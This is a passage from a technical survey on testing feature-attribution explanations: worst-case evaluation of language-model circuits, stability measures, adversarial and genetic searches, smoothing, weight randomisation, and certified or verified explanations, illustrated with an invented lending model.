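The tail error protects a lender more directly, because it limits how far the average error can rise when the mix of applicants changes. Replacing everyone with people from the worst-explained 5% makes those people 20 times as common and raises the average to the tail error. In the invented sample of 1,000, the tail error is 0.16, so the average can exceed 0.16 only if some kind of applicant becomes more than 20 times as common or new kinds appear. The sample's tail error is only an estimate, so the real limit may be higher. A lender that also keeps the error for each group can recompute the average whenever the mix changes, and should draw a new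 sample when it enters a new market.

### Testing circuit explanations on their worst inputs

Researchers who study the internals of language models face the same problem with averages. They often explain a behaviour by identifying a circuit, a small set of the network's components and connections that supposedly performs one task. They usually test a circuit by switching off everything outside it and checking whether the predictions stay the same on average.

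uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso looked at the worst cases instead, for three circuits that other researchers had published. The tasks were completing a sentence with the name of the person who receives an object, completing a range of years with a later year, and naming the next parameter in the documentation of a Python function. To switch off a connection outside the circuit, they replaced the signal it carries with the signal from a different, randomly chosen input for the same task. They then measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the full model's predictions for the next word and the circuit's, which is zero when the two are identical and has no upper limit. For each task they combined 1,000 inputs with 1,000 replacement inputs, making a million pairs.

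| Task | Mean divergence | 99th percentile | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Python parameters | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Years | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

Each input appears in a thousand of the million pairs, so the pairs are not independent. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest treating the sample as 1,000 cases. On that basis, the true 99th percentile is, with about 93% confidence, no higher than the sample's 99.5th percentile.

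The worst case for the names task uses an ordinary sentence in which Tiffany and Sean go to a house and Sean gives someone a basketball. The full model correctly predicts "Tiffany", while the circuit's top prediction is "them". For the Python task, seven of the ten worst pairs shared one replacement input with a parameter called "file", and the circuit often predicted "file" even though the function being documented had no such parameter. The circuit for the years task did better, and its top prediction matched the full model's in all ten of its worst cases.

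The exact divergences need checking, however. In one of the ten worst cases for names, the circuit and the full model both have "Allison" as their top prediction, yet the listed divergence is 13.50. Two sets of predictions that clearly favor the same name can hardly diverge that much, so either the divergence or the listed predictions must be wrong. The circuit's wrong answers are better evidence than the size of the divergences, because anyone with the model can reproduce those answers.

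uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that the names circuit fails most with romantic objects, because six of the ten worst pairs involve a kiss or a necklace. But four of the six repeat a single sentence about Erica and Justin. The ten pairs contain only six different sentences, three with a romantic object and three with a basketball. They report further evidence for the pattern, but the ten worst cases alone would be a poor basis for it, for the same reason that the worst subgroup in a search often turns out to be ordinary. A new sample, with equal numbers of sentences about each object, would be a fair test.

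The researchers who found the circuits had used replacement inputs that closely resembled the original, with the same place and object in the names task, for instance. Testing the circuits with less similar replacements could therefore be unfair. But uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso reply that changing the place and object should do no harm because, according to the published account of the names circuit, neither plays a part in it. When they repeated the test with closely matched replacements, the averages improved, but the worst case for names was still more than 15 standard deviations above the mean.

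Sampling can expose such failures but can't rule them out. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) search for circuits whose outputs provably stay within a set tolerance of the full network's across a given region of inputs. They join the network and the circuit into one larger network with a shared input, then use verification software to check whether any input in the region makes the two outputs differ by more than the tolerance. If the software finds none, the limit holds for every input in the region, including those that sampling would miss. They use a similar check for the replacement signals. In their experiments, very small changes to the input made circuits chosen by sampling disagree with the network. So far they have done this for image models of the size that verification researchers normally use, not for language models.

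## Searching for small input changes that alter an explanation

Two almost identical applicants would expect almost the same explanation, but a random sample of refused applicants contains few such pairs, so a stability test creates them. The tester tries small changes to one application that leave the model's prediction nearly the same, and looks for the one that alters the explanation most. If a lender records income to the nearest £1,000, for example, the tester could sensibly search every income that rounds to the recorded figure.

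### Two measures of instability

Write $\phi(x)$ for the attribution of input $x$. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, divide the change in the explanation by the change in the input, and take the largest ratio within a distance $\epsilon$:

$$L(x)=\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\epsilon}\frac{\|\phi(x)-\phi(x')\|}{\|x-x'\|}$$

This is the local Lipschitz estimate. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, leave out the division and call the result max-sensitivity:

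$$S(x)=\max_{\|x'-x\|\le r}\|\phi(x')-\phi(x)\|$$

A lower value indicates more stability on both measures, but neither has a natural threshold for passing. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola use theirs only to compare explainers. Neither formula includes the model's output, so a tester who wants the prediction to stay nearly fixed has to add that as a condition on $x'$.

A model that scores $\max(3a,3b)$ gives the input $(1.00, 0.99)$ a score of 3. The gradient there is $(3,0)$, because only $a$ affects the score when the changes are small. At $(0.99, 1.00)$ the score is still 3, but the gradient is $(0,3)$. The inputs are 0.0141 apart and the gradients are 4.24 apart, a ratio of 300. Yet both gradients correctly describe how the model responds to small changes. Adding 0.001 to $a$ raises the score by 0.003 at the first input and leaves it unchanged at the second.

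A thorough search would find an even higher ratio. The nearest inputs with the other gradient lie just across the line $a=b$, 0.0071 from the first point. There, the ratio is about 600 and the score is 0.015 lower. If the first point were closer to the line, the ratio would be higher, with no upper limit, while max-sensitivity would stay at 4.24. Yeh and colleagues prefer max-sensitivity partly because it is always finite when the explanation's values are finite.

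On the same pair of inputs, integrated gradients is as unstable as the gradient. With zero as the reference input, it gives all 3 points to $a$ at the first input and all 3 to $b$ at the second. SHAP gives 1.515 to $a$ and 1.485 to $b$ at the first input, and the two credits swap at the second. Its ratio is 3, a hundredth of the gradient's. SHAP is more stable here because it measures something that changes less between the two inputs. Its credits are also correct, but they don't show that a slightly higher $b$ would have no effect at the first input.

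Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola think that whether an explanation should be more stable than the model it describes depends on its purpose. A developer tracing a fault wants to see everything that influenced the output, including erratic influences. Someone who wants to learn about the subject the model was trained on needs the influences that hold across nearby inputs, so Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola would require that explanation to be at least as stable as the model.

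Explainers that sample at random can seem sensitive to an input change that has no effect. If two runs of LIME on the same application differ by 0.05, comparing two applications that are 0.001 apart can give a ratio of explanation change to input change of about 50 from sampling alone. The tester should use the same random draws for both inputs, or first measure how much the explanation varies across repeated runs on the same input.

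Small continuous changes also make little sense for categorical features. For the COMPAS records, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola therefore compared each defendant's explanation only with those of similar defendants among about 600 test cases. This is quick and uses only real people's records, but it can't detect instability for a defendant with no close neighbour in the sample.

### Early image experiments and the role of curvature

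Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, introduced deliberate searches for small input changes that alter an explanation. Their changes to images were too slight for a person to notice, but they drastically altered gradient-based explanations without changing the predicted class. In an example from Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, altering a photograph of a bull mastiff moved the network's probability for that breed only from 0.7308 to 0.7307, but the two saliency maps looked very different. On handwritten digits, small changes noticeably affected all the explainers they tested, LIME most of all. If anything, the comparison understated the effect on LIME and SHAP, because the search tried only 40 inputs for them and 200 for the others.

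Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, offer a geometric account. All the inputs with a given score form a surface, and the gradient at each point is perpendicular to it. Moving along the surface leaves the score unchanged, but the gradient turns wherever the surface bends. How far it can turn depends on how sharply the surface curves and how far the input moves. In the $\max(3a,3b)$ example, the inputs that score 3 form an L shape with its corner at $(1,1)$. Moving along the L from one input to the other turns the gradient through a right angle at the corner.

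Many networks consist largely of ReLU units, which return the larger of zero and their input, so they contain many corners. Dombrowski and her co-authors smooth these corners by replacing each ReLU with the softplus function, $\log(1+e^{\beta x})/\beta$. A smaller $\beta$ gives a rounder corner. The effect on $\max(3a,3b)$ is easy to calculate because this function equals $3b$ plus the ReLU of $3a-3b$.

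| Version of the model | Score at both inputs | Gradient at (1.00, 0.99) | Ratio between the two inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.00 | 3.00, 0.00 | 300 |
| $\beta=100$ | 3.00 | 2.86, 0.14 | 272 |
| $\beta=10$ | 3.06 | 1.72, 1.28 | 45 |
| $\beta=1$ | 3.68 | 1.52, 1.48 | 4.5 |

At $\beta=1$ the gradient is much more stable, but the smoothed model scores these inputs at 3.68 instead of 3. The explanation is faithful if the lender also uses the smoothed model to make its decisions. If the lender decides with the original model and smooths only the copy it explains, applicants get an accurate explanation of a different model from the one that scored them.

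*Efficiently Training Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (2022) takes the first route and builds the smoothing into the deployed network. The network learns $\beta$ during training, with a penalty on large values. Each softplus unit turns an input of zero into a positive output, and this output grows as more units are stacked. With $\beta=1$, a chain of $n$ units turns zero into $\log(n+1)$. The paper adds a correcting term to each unit to prevent this growth.

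### Random, gradient-based and genetic search

The worst explanation a search finds is a lower limit on how bad the true worst case is. In random search, the simplest kind, the tester draws nearby inputs at random, explains each one and keeps the largest change in the explanation. For example, *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (Myana, Jha and Wu, 2026) tries 50 random changes per image in its main test. Fifty draws have about a 64% chance of including at least one misleading explanation if 2% of nearby inputs have one, but only about a 0.02% chance if five in a million do.

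A gradient-based search calculates which small change would alter the explanation most, makes it, and repeats. This takes far fewer attempts, but it requires access to the model's internals and a differentiable explainer. The search can also get stuck. In the $\max(3a,3b)$ example, the gradient is $(3,0)$ for every input with $a>b$, so it doesn't indicate which way the corner lies. Researchers avoid this by smoothing the ReLU units during the search.

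*SAFARI* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) uses a genetic algorithm that needs only the model's outputs and the explanations. It starts with 1,000 randomly altered copies of an image. Copies whose explanations differ most from the original's are more likely to become parents. Copies that change the predicted class count as failures. Pairs of parents exchange half their pixel values, and the algorithm then changes a few more at random. It repeats this for 500 generations. The table compares this method with random search, using 500,000 samples for each and averaging over 100 images per data set.

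| Images | Max-sensitivity, random | Max-sensitivity, genetic | Lipschitz, random | Lipschitz, genetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 15.2 | 36.1 | 2.8 | 13.7 |
| Small photographs | 38.5 | 328.1 | 40.2 | 314.9 |
| Faces | 11.3 | 192.2 | 3.6 | 65.6 |

On the faces, the largest change from half a million random attempts was only a seventeenth the size of the one the genetic search found. A good result from a few dozen random changes is therefore weak evidence about the worst case. That result may still be more relevant than the worst case if the changes in real use are accidental, such as rounding or typing errors.

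### How common the misleading inputs are

Huang and colleagues also estimate what share of nearby inputs have a misleading explanation. They count an explanation as misleading if the predicted class stays the same but the correlation between the new attribution map and the original falls below 0.4.

These inputs can be so rare that random sampling is unlikely to find one. Huang and colleagues therefore use subset simulation, a method from reliability engineering that breaks a very small probability into a product of larger ones. The method first finds the amount of change that a tenth of random copies exceed. It then generates new copies that all exceed that amount, finds the higher amount that a tenth of those exceed, and repeats. Five steps reach an event with a probability of one in 100,000.

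For ten digit images, the typical share of small changes that altered the explanation was about five in a million. Huang and colleagues calculate that plain random sampling would need 11.3 million samples to match the precision their method achieves with 15,000. But the 15,000 appears to leave out the 250 intermediate steps used to produce each new sample, and every step requires computing another explanation. Counting those steps reduces the saving to about threefold, though it is still very large for much rarer events.

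The two measures can give very different impressions of the same network. Huang and colleagues trained a face classifier in several ways and tested each version on 100 images.

| Training method | Lowest correlation found, average | Typical share misleading |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.08 | 4 in 10 billion |
| With a penalty on curvature | 0.09 | less than $10^{-43}$ |
| On adversarially altered images | 0.55 | less than $10^{-43}$ |

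The curvature penalty made misleading inputs too rare for the method to measure, yet the genetic search still found explanations almost as bad as before. The penalty would protect very well against accidental changes but hardly at all against deliberate ones. Adversarial training, which teaches a network to classify images altered to fool it, improved both measures but made the network less accurate.

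The typical shares come from averaging logarithms over images, which can hide an image with severe problems. Suppose half the inputs near one image are misleading, and one in 10 billion is misleading near each of nine others. The ordinary average is 5%, but averaging the logarithms gives about one in a billion.

Huang and colleagues also count it as a failure when a small input change alters the predicted class but not the explanation. An unchanged explanation isn't always a fault, though. If a lender uses a linear model with a cut-off of 0.65, a small change that moves an applicant's score from 0.649 to 0.651 can reverse the decision, but a faithful explainer should give nearly identical attributions before and after.

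### Separating fragile networks from fragile explainers

Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Robustness* that existing stability tests partly measure the network, not just the explainer. A poorly trained network may process two images quite differently even if they look the same to a person, and a good explainer should then give them different explanations. The paper calls for a measure that depends only on the explainer.

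Their proposal changes which inputs count as similar. An altered image qualifies only if it is close to the original and the network's raw score for the predicted class has moved by no more than $\delta$. The measure is the average change in the explanation over such images, not the largest:

$$\mathrm{OSR}(x)=\mathbb{E}_{x'}\big[\|\phi(x)-\phi(x')\|\big]$$

To produce the images, they train a separate image generator on about 1,500 copies of each original.

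They tested the measure on digits, small photographs and chest X-rays, training one accurate and one inaccurate network for each. The accurate digit network was right 99.1% of the time and the inaccurate one 69.0%. An existing sensitivity measure ranked the explainers differently on the two networks. On the photographs, integrated gradients came last for the accurate network and fourth for the inaccurate one. On the X-rays, guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method, fell from third to last. The new measure gave the same order for both networks on every data set.

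A consistent ranking of explainers can still be wrong. The measure depends on the size of the credits, so dividing an explainer's credits by 100 would improve its result a hundredfold on every network. An explainer that always returned the same attribution would rank first every time. Requiring similar outputs also doesn't separate changes in the network's behaviour from faults in the explainer. In the $\max(3a,3b)$ example, the network outputs exactly 3 for both inputs, so they count as similar, and the measure penalises the gradient for changing correctly.

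Kiourti and colleagues' method for generating similar images is also questionable. The formula they print for training the generator penalises an image until its score for the predicted class has dropped by at least $\delta$, which pushes images away from the original score. They set $\delta$ at 5, and a drop of 5 cuts the odds of the predicted class by a factor of about 150 if the other classes' scores stay the same.

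Their objection is still good, and its importance depends on who is testing. A lender that has already chosen its model needs to know what applicants will receive from the model and the explainer together. Someone choosing an explainer for many models needs to know whether the model or the explainer is at fault. They could find out by checking the explanation for each input in the search's worst pair against the written criterion. If both explanations pass, the model's behaviour changed between the inputs. If either fails, the explainer misdescribed the model.

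### Attempts to stabilise attributions

SmoothGrad averages the gradient over many noisy copies of the input. In the $\max(3a,3b)$ example, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 on each feature changes the gradient at the first input from $(3,0)$ to about $(1.58,1.42)$ and cuts the ratio from 300 to 17. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves that more noise lowers the limit on how fast the averaged gradient can change. But the averaged gradient describes a wider neighbourhood and mispredicts the effect of very small changes. At the first input, it implies that adding 0.001 to $a$ raises the score by about 0.0016, when the true increase is 0.003.

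Yeh and colleagues argue that moderate smoothing can make explanations more faithful as well as more stable. On handwritten digits, smoothing cut the plain gradient's max-sensitivity from 0.86 to 0.23 and its infidelity, the squared forecasting error, from 4.12 to 1.84. On small photographs, infidelity fell from 15.99 to 13.94 but max-sensitivity stayed at 1.15. Kiourti and colleagues found that SmoothGrad was the second most stable explainer they tested but the least faithful. The two results don't conflict, because Kiourti and colleagues measured faithfulness by correlation, which ignores the size of the credits.

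More stable explanations didn't clearly help people in a small experiment by Yeh and colleagues. Sixteen participants had to work out whether a classifier relied on a picture or its caption. They were right 47% of the time with plain gradients and 50% with smoothed ones, which is no better than guessing. They were right 88% of the time with an explanation designed to minimise infidelity, but the researchers had built it by removing one half of the image or the other, which matched the choice participants had to make.

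Developers who can retrain the model can also try to train it to give more stable explanations. *Proper Network Interpretability Helps Adversarial Robustness in Classification* (2020) compared explanations before and after an attack on 200 test images. Under strong enough attacks, most of the training methods that directly penalise changes in the explanation kept it more stable than adversarial training did.

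Myana and colleagues change how integrated gradients divides the credit. At each of 200 steps from a black image to the real one, their method shares out the change in the model's output using the weights

$$w_i=\frac{\exp(g_i^2/\tau)}{\sum_j\exp(g_j^2/\tau)}$$

where $g_i$ is the gradient for pixel value $i$. A larger $\tau$ makes the shares more equal, so a sudden jump in one gradient has less effect. They set $\tau$ at 3 after trying a wide range of values.

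Across six networks, the method's max-sensitivity was 31 to 200 times lower than that of the next-best explainer. The advantage shrinks to between 1.4 and 13 times on a relative measure, which divides the change in the explanation by the explanation's size and the change in the input by the input's size. Much of the improvement in max-sensitivity therefore seems to come from spreading credit over so many pixel values that each value's share is tiny. Myana and colleagues report that the advantage persists when they choose the input changes adversarially. The method also did about as well as the best alternatives on tests of whether it ranks pixels faithfully.

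But with a large enough $\tau$, every pixel would get the same credit regardless of what the network had learned. Myana and colleagues warn that stability alone doesn't guarantee a faithful explanation, and they found that faithfulness declined when $\tau$ was too high. In the $\max(3a,3b)$ example, their setting of $\tau = 3$ lowers the ratio only from 300 to 272. Their proof that a larger $\tau$ limits instability assumes that the model has no sharp corners.

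### Randomising the model's weights

An explainer that ignores its input is as stable as possible. If it gives $a$ and $b$ a credit of 1.5 each for every input, its max-sensitivity and Lipschitz estimate are both zero. Yeh and colleagues point out that a constant explanation like this always has the best possible max-sensitivity.

In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues proposed a test that catches the constant explainer. The test replaces some or all of the model's trained weights with random numbers and checks whether the explanation changes. If it stays the same, it can't depend on the trained values of those weights. Suppose randomising the weights turns $\max(3a,3b)$ into $\max(-2a,5b)$. At $(1.00,0.99)$ the gradient changes from $(3,0)$ to $(0,5)$, as it should. The constant explainer still returns 1.5 and 1.5, so it fails. Adebayo and his colleagues found that several saliency methods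 also produced the same maps after randomisation.

Yeh and colleagues repeated the test on a photograph classifier, randomising only its final layer. The table shows the rank correlation between the explanations before and after, where a lower number means the explanation changed more. Square removal is an explainer they designed to predict the effect of deleting square patches.

| Explainer | Positive and negative credits | Absolute values |
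|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.17 | 0.57 |
| Smoothed gradient | 0.10 | 0.62 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.18 | 0.61 |
| Smoothed integrated gradients | 0.16 | 0.62 |
| Square removal | 0.13 | 0.28 |

All five explanations changed a great deal when shown with their signs, but four of them still looked fairly similar when shown without signs, although the underlying calculations were the same. A tester who displays absolute values, as the original saliency method does, could therefore reject a gradient explainer that would pass with its signs visible.

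A high correlation doesn't prove that the explainer is faulty, especially when most of the network is intact. Suppose a network's early layers multiply one pixel by 5 and leave another unchanged, and its final layer adds the results. The gradient is $(5,1)$. If randomisation makes the final layer subtract the first result, the gradient becomes $(-5,1)$. The absolute values are the same, and they are correct for both networks, because each responds five times as strongly to the first pixel as to the second.

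The image itself can cause a similar problem, because some explainers multiply each pixel's gradient by its value, which gives every black pixel a score of zero whatever the model's weights are. For a white digit on a black background, the maps from before and after the weights are randomised will both show the digit's outline. Comparing only the non-black pixels would be fairer.

An explainer can also pass the test when its credits are meaningless. For example, it could use the model's weights to seed a random number generator and return the resulting list for every input. This explainer is perfectly stable because its output doesn't depend on the input. It also passes the randomisation test, since changing the weights changes the list. Measuring its infidelity would reveal the problem.

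## Proving how far an explanation can change

A search that finds a bad explanation proves the worst case is at least that bad, but failing to find one proves very little. The genetic search by Huang and colleagues found far larger changes than random search did, and a better search might find larger ones still. To rule out worse failures, a tester needs a certificate, which is a proof that no change within a stated set can worsen the explanation by more than a stated amount.

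The invented lender's model is simple enough to certify by hand. Suppose the lender rounds income to the nearest £1,000. The applicant with a recorded income of £30,000 and nine years of credit history then earns between £29,500 and £30,500. Income is the smaller of the model's two inputs throughout that range, so integrated gradients with a baseline of zero assigns credit history zero and income between 0.295 and 0.305. This proof covers every income in the range, including those a search would never try.

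Nobody can work through a neural network like this by hand. Researchers have instead tried adding noise to the explainer's input, sampling the possible changes, and using software to reason about the network's weights. These methods differ in which changes they cover and what they prove about those changes.

### Certifying an attribution map pixel by pixel

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, certify maps from any attribution method for images. They first simplify the map by recording only whether each pixel's credit is in the top $K$%. They then add random noise to the image 100 times, recompute the map each time, and let the noisy maps vote on each pixel. A pixel is labelled important or unimportant if the probability of that vote is above a threshold $\tau$. Otherwise it gets no label. The labels are guaranteed for all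 changes to the image shorter than

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\tau)$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With their usual settings of $\sigma=0.15$ and $\tau=0.75$, $R$ is 0.10.

The proof works because a small change to the image barely changes the cloud of noisy copies around it. If the centres of two clouds are less than $R$ apart, a vote above 75% in one can't be below 50% in the other. Anani and colleagues slightly overstate the result as a guarantee that a labelled pixel keeps its label. A pixel with a 76% vote could have only 51% in a nearby image and lose its label, but it can't switch between important and unimportant.

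The changes covered are also small. Their length is the Euclidean distance over the whole image, which has 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each. If the values run from 0 to 1 in the usual 256 levels, raising them all by one level is a change of length 1.5, or 15 times the limit. More noise extends the radius, but it makes most maps less stable and the network less accurate on the noisy copies. The largest radius tested was 0.22.

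The calculation needs no more access to the model than the explainer does, but it takes a lot of computation. RISE, an explainer that hides random parts of an image and records the effect on the score, uses 6,000 masked copies for one map, so certifying one RISE map with 100 samples takes 600,000 runs of the model. Anani and colleagues limited their tests to 100 images because of the computation required. Stricter thresholds need even more samples. At $\tau=0.95$ they could certify no pixels for any method. This was inevitable with 100 samples, because even if the true probability were only 0.95, all 100 maps would agree 0.6% of the time, which is more than the 0.1% error rate they allowed.

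They tested 12 attribution methods on five image classifiers. For maps computed at the input pixels, RISE had the highest share of certified pixels. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the score backwards through the network and divides it among the units in each layer, was second. The other methods that work backwards from the output, including integrated gradients, had almost no certified pixels. The much coarser maps computed at the network's last spatial layer were generally more stable.

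A map can have a high share of certified pixels and still be uninformative. If an explainer ranked pixels at random and $K$ were 5, each pixel would fall outside the top 5% in 95% of the noisy maps. With enough samples, the method would certify every pixel as unimportant.

Similarly, plain gradients and guided backpropagation at the last layer had very high certified shares because they produced almost the same grid pattern whatever the noise. To test whether the certified pixels were in the right place, Anani and colleagues joined four images of different classes into one and explained one class at a time. The two methods picked out the right image no better than chance. Yet deleting the pixels they marked as important sharply reduced the network's confidence, which testers usually take as a sign of faithfulness. Anani and colleagues suspect that deleting pixels in a grid pattern disrupts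 the network wherever the relevant object is. A map can therefore be certifiably stable and do well on a deletion test without locating the relevant object.

Anyone who relies on such a certificate also has to show the reader the map produced by the vote, because the certificate doesn't cover the explainer's original map. It doesn't cover the network's classification either.

### Sampling the features an explanation leaves out

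Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, instead test whether the prediction changes when the model sees more features than the explanation includes. They treat the features with the highest credits, usually the top quarter, as the explanation, hide the rest from the model, and then reveal up to $r$ of the hidden features. In one example, the model recognised a loggerhead sea turtle from only the patches of a photograph chosen by LIME, but revealing three more patches changed the prediction to a coral reef.

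An explanation is hard stable at radius $r$ if revealing up to $r$ more features never changes the prediction. Checking every possible addition soon becomes infeasible as $r$ grows. Jin and colleagues divide each image into 196 patches and include 49 in the explanation. There are 529,544 ways to reveal up to three of the other 147 patches, and nearly a quadrillion ways to reveal ten. They therefore estimate the stability rate, the share of these additions that leave the prediction unchanged. An explanation with a high rate is soft stable.

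To estimate the rate, the tester draws $N$ additions at random, with every possible addition equally likely, and counts how many preserve the prediction. By Hoeffding's inequality, the estimate is within $\varepsilon$ of the true rate with probability at least $1-\delta$ if

$$N \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

| Margin of error, $\varepsilon$ | Confidence, $1-\delta$ | Samples needed |
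|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 90% | 150 |
| 0.05 | 95% | 738 |
| 0.01 | 90% | 14,979 |
| 0.01 | 95% | 18,445 |

Jin and colleagues used 150 samples. This number doesn't depend on how many features the input has, and the tester needs only the model's predictions. The confidence level applies to one explanation at a time, so at 90%, the guarantee allows about 5,000 of 50,000 estimates to be wrong by more than 0.10. To be 90% confident that all 50,000 are within 0.10, the tester needs only 691 samples for each, because $N$ grows with the logarithm of $1/\delta$.

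The guarantee permits some changes to break the explanation. Suppose one of the 147 hidden patches changes the prediction whenever it is revealed. Only 2% of the additions of up to three patches include it, so the stability rate is 98%. Jin and colleagues also offer a test that takes less computation and that they say certifies hard stability. If 22 random additions all preserve the prediction, the tester can be 90% confident that at most 10% of additions would change it. That is much weaker than hard stability, and in this example the test would miss the harmful patch 64% of the time. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that their certificates are statistical and may not be enough for high-stakes uses where somebody could choose the change deliberately.

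A soft stable explanation can also be wrong about the original prediction, because the test compares each result only with the prediction from the explanation's own features. Suppose the lender approves an applicant with an income of £70,000 and eight years of credit history, and the explanation names only their phone number, which the model ignores. With the income and history set to zero, the score is 0.20 and the model refuses the loan. Revealing either one alone leaves the score at 0.20. The explanation is therefore hard stable at radius 1, although the model approved the applicant without using the phone number. A tester should first check that the named features reproduce the real decision.

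Anton Xue and colleagues had earlier certified hard stability by smoothing the model. Their smoothed model averages its predictions over many copies of the input in which each feature survives with probability $\lambda$. Revealing one more feature can affect only the copies in which that feature survives, so it changes the probability of any class by at most $\lambda$. The leading class's advantage over the runner-up therefore shrinks by at most $2\lambda$, and the guaranteed radius is

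$$r=\frac{\text{advantage}}{2\lambda}$$

The advantage can't be more than 1, so the radius is at most two features when $\lambda=0.25$ and one when $\lambda=0.5$. Stronger smoothing extends the radius but hides more of the input and makes the model less accurate. The guarantee applies only to the smoothed model, so a lender would have to make its decisions with that model.

Jin and colleagues don't need smoothing for their certificates, but they found that smoothing while keeping at least half the features usually raised the stability rate with little loss of accuracy. They also prove that smoothing reduces an upper limit on the share of harmful additions by a factor of $\lambda$. The proof assumes that smoothing doesn't change the score's distance from the decision boundary, which may not be true.

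An experiment compared five ways of choosing the features on 2,000 images and 10,653 tweets. On images, LIME and SHAP were more stable than the gradient-based methods, and random choices were the least stable. On tweets, all five were about equally stable.

### Features that guarantee the prediction

A sufficient reason, also called an abductive explanation, is a set of features whose values guarantee the model's decision under any allowed change to the other features. The relevance error for the decision is therefore zero within the allowed changes.

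For the applicant with £30,000 and nine years of history, income alone is a sufficient reason for the refusal, because no credit history could raise the score above 0.50. Credit history alone is not a sufficient reason, because the applicant would be approved with a higher income. If the applicant had only three years of history, either feature alone would be a sufficient reason. An explanation that named only income would then be provably correct, but it would mislead an applicant who took it as advice, because a higher income alone would not get them the loan.

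The usual way to find a sufficient reason starts with every feature fixed. The explainer frees one feature and uses a verifier, software that proves properties of networks, to check whether any allowed input now changes the prediction. If none does, the feature stays free. The features still fixed at the end form a minimal explanation, meaning that none can be dropped without losing the guarantee, although a different set might be smaller. *VeriX*, a well-known tool that works this way, makes one query per feature, so its run time increases with the size of the input, as *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (2025) confirmed on enlarged images of digits. Each query can take exponential time in the worst case.

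Testing each feature separately and then letting all those that pass vary together would be faster, but it can give a false guarantee. If the lender approved anyone with either a high enough income or a long enough credit history, an applicant who qualified on both, with £70,000 and eight years, would stay approved if either one changed, but not necessarily if both did.

In *FAME*, Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026) found a safe way to free many features at once. They calculate limits on how much each feature could help each rival class catch up with the predicted class. The table is based on their example, in which rival A trails by 10 points and rival B by 20.

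| Feature | Most it could help rival A | Most it could help rival B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 8 |
| 2 | 7 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |

FAME frees feature 3 first because it uses up at most 30% of either lead. It can then free feature 1, which brings the totals to 5 and 11. Freeing feature 2 too would bring rival A's total to 12, more than its deficit of 10, so feature 2 stays fixed. The limits are conservative, so freeing feature 2 might be harmless. FAME recalculates tighter limits after each round, and an exact verifier can then test any features still fixed.

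Boumazouza and colleagues compared FAME with *VeriX+*, an improved version of *VeriX*, on images of digits and road signs. They averaged the results over images for which an allowed change could alter the model's prediction.

| Network | VeriX+ | FAME alone | FAME followed by VeriX+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 280 features, 14 s | 225 features, 9 s | 224 features, 14 s |
| Digits, convolutional | 160 features, 57 s | 122 features, 6 s | 114 features, 34 s |
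| Road signs, fully connected | 313 features, 56 s | 333 features, 5 s | 333 features, 9 s |
| Road signs, convolutional | 338 features, 185 s | 322 features, 7 s | 322 features, 138 s |

FAME was much faster on its own, and its explanations were shorter for three of the four networks. But all four networks are tiny by current standards; the fully connected one for digits has two hidden layers of ten units each. The guarantees also cover only small changes, up to 0.05 per pixel for the digits and 0.01 for the road signs. Allowing larger changes makes the explanations longer.

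Even the shortest explanations in the table average 114 of a digit's 784 pixels, which is too many to read as a list of reasons. On a somewhat larger network that classifies small colour photographs, the exact methods ran out of time or memory. FAME's main search took about 32 minutes per image on a powerful graphics processor and freed 476 of the 1,024 pixels on average, leaving 548 in the explanation. The paper gives an average of 241 freed pixels for the complete procedure, which would leave 783. Both averages leave more than half the picture in the explanation, but they probably come from different sets of images, because the last stage can only free more pixels.

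Some of that length comes from verifier timeouts, because the usual method keeps a feature in the explanation to be safe when its query doesn't finish. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025) shows this with a classifier for breast cancer data that has nine features. The usual method kept features 6, 7 and 9 in the explanation. The verifier had found a change to feature 6 that altered the prediction, but it had timed out on features 7 and 9.

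De Palma and colleagues label unresolved features separately and let them vary in later queries. For the same patient, their method found that features 6, 8 and 9 could alter the prediction and left feature 7 unresolved. The explanation is longer, but the reader can see which features the verifier has shown to matter. On a digit classifier with about 230,000 non-linear units, the usual explanation covered much of the image, while the pixels shown to matter covered only a small part and suggested how one digit could turn into another.

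These methods need the model's weights, so a lender can't use them if it buys scores from a company that keeps its model secret. They don't smooth the model, so the guarantee applies to the network that makes the decisions. However, the larger networks in these experiments were trained to resist small input changes, and such training can reduce accuracy, as it did for the face classifier that Huang and colleagues tested.

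Credit models may be easier to handle than image models because they often have far fewer features. A model with 20 features needs only about 20 queries, and a sufficient reason with three or four features would be short enough to read. Boumazouza and colleagues note that sufficient reasons are practical to compute for some simpler classifiers but hard for random forests and neural networks. A short sufficient reason also may not exist. If an approval depends on 15 of the 20 features, the sufficient reason has to include all 15.

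### Withholding an explanation without a certificate

A lender could show only certified explanations and send the remaining cases to staff. An uncertified explanation may still be right, so how many people have to wait for staff depends partly on how well the test works.

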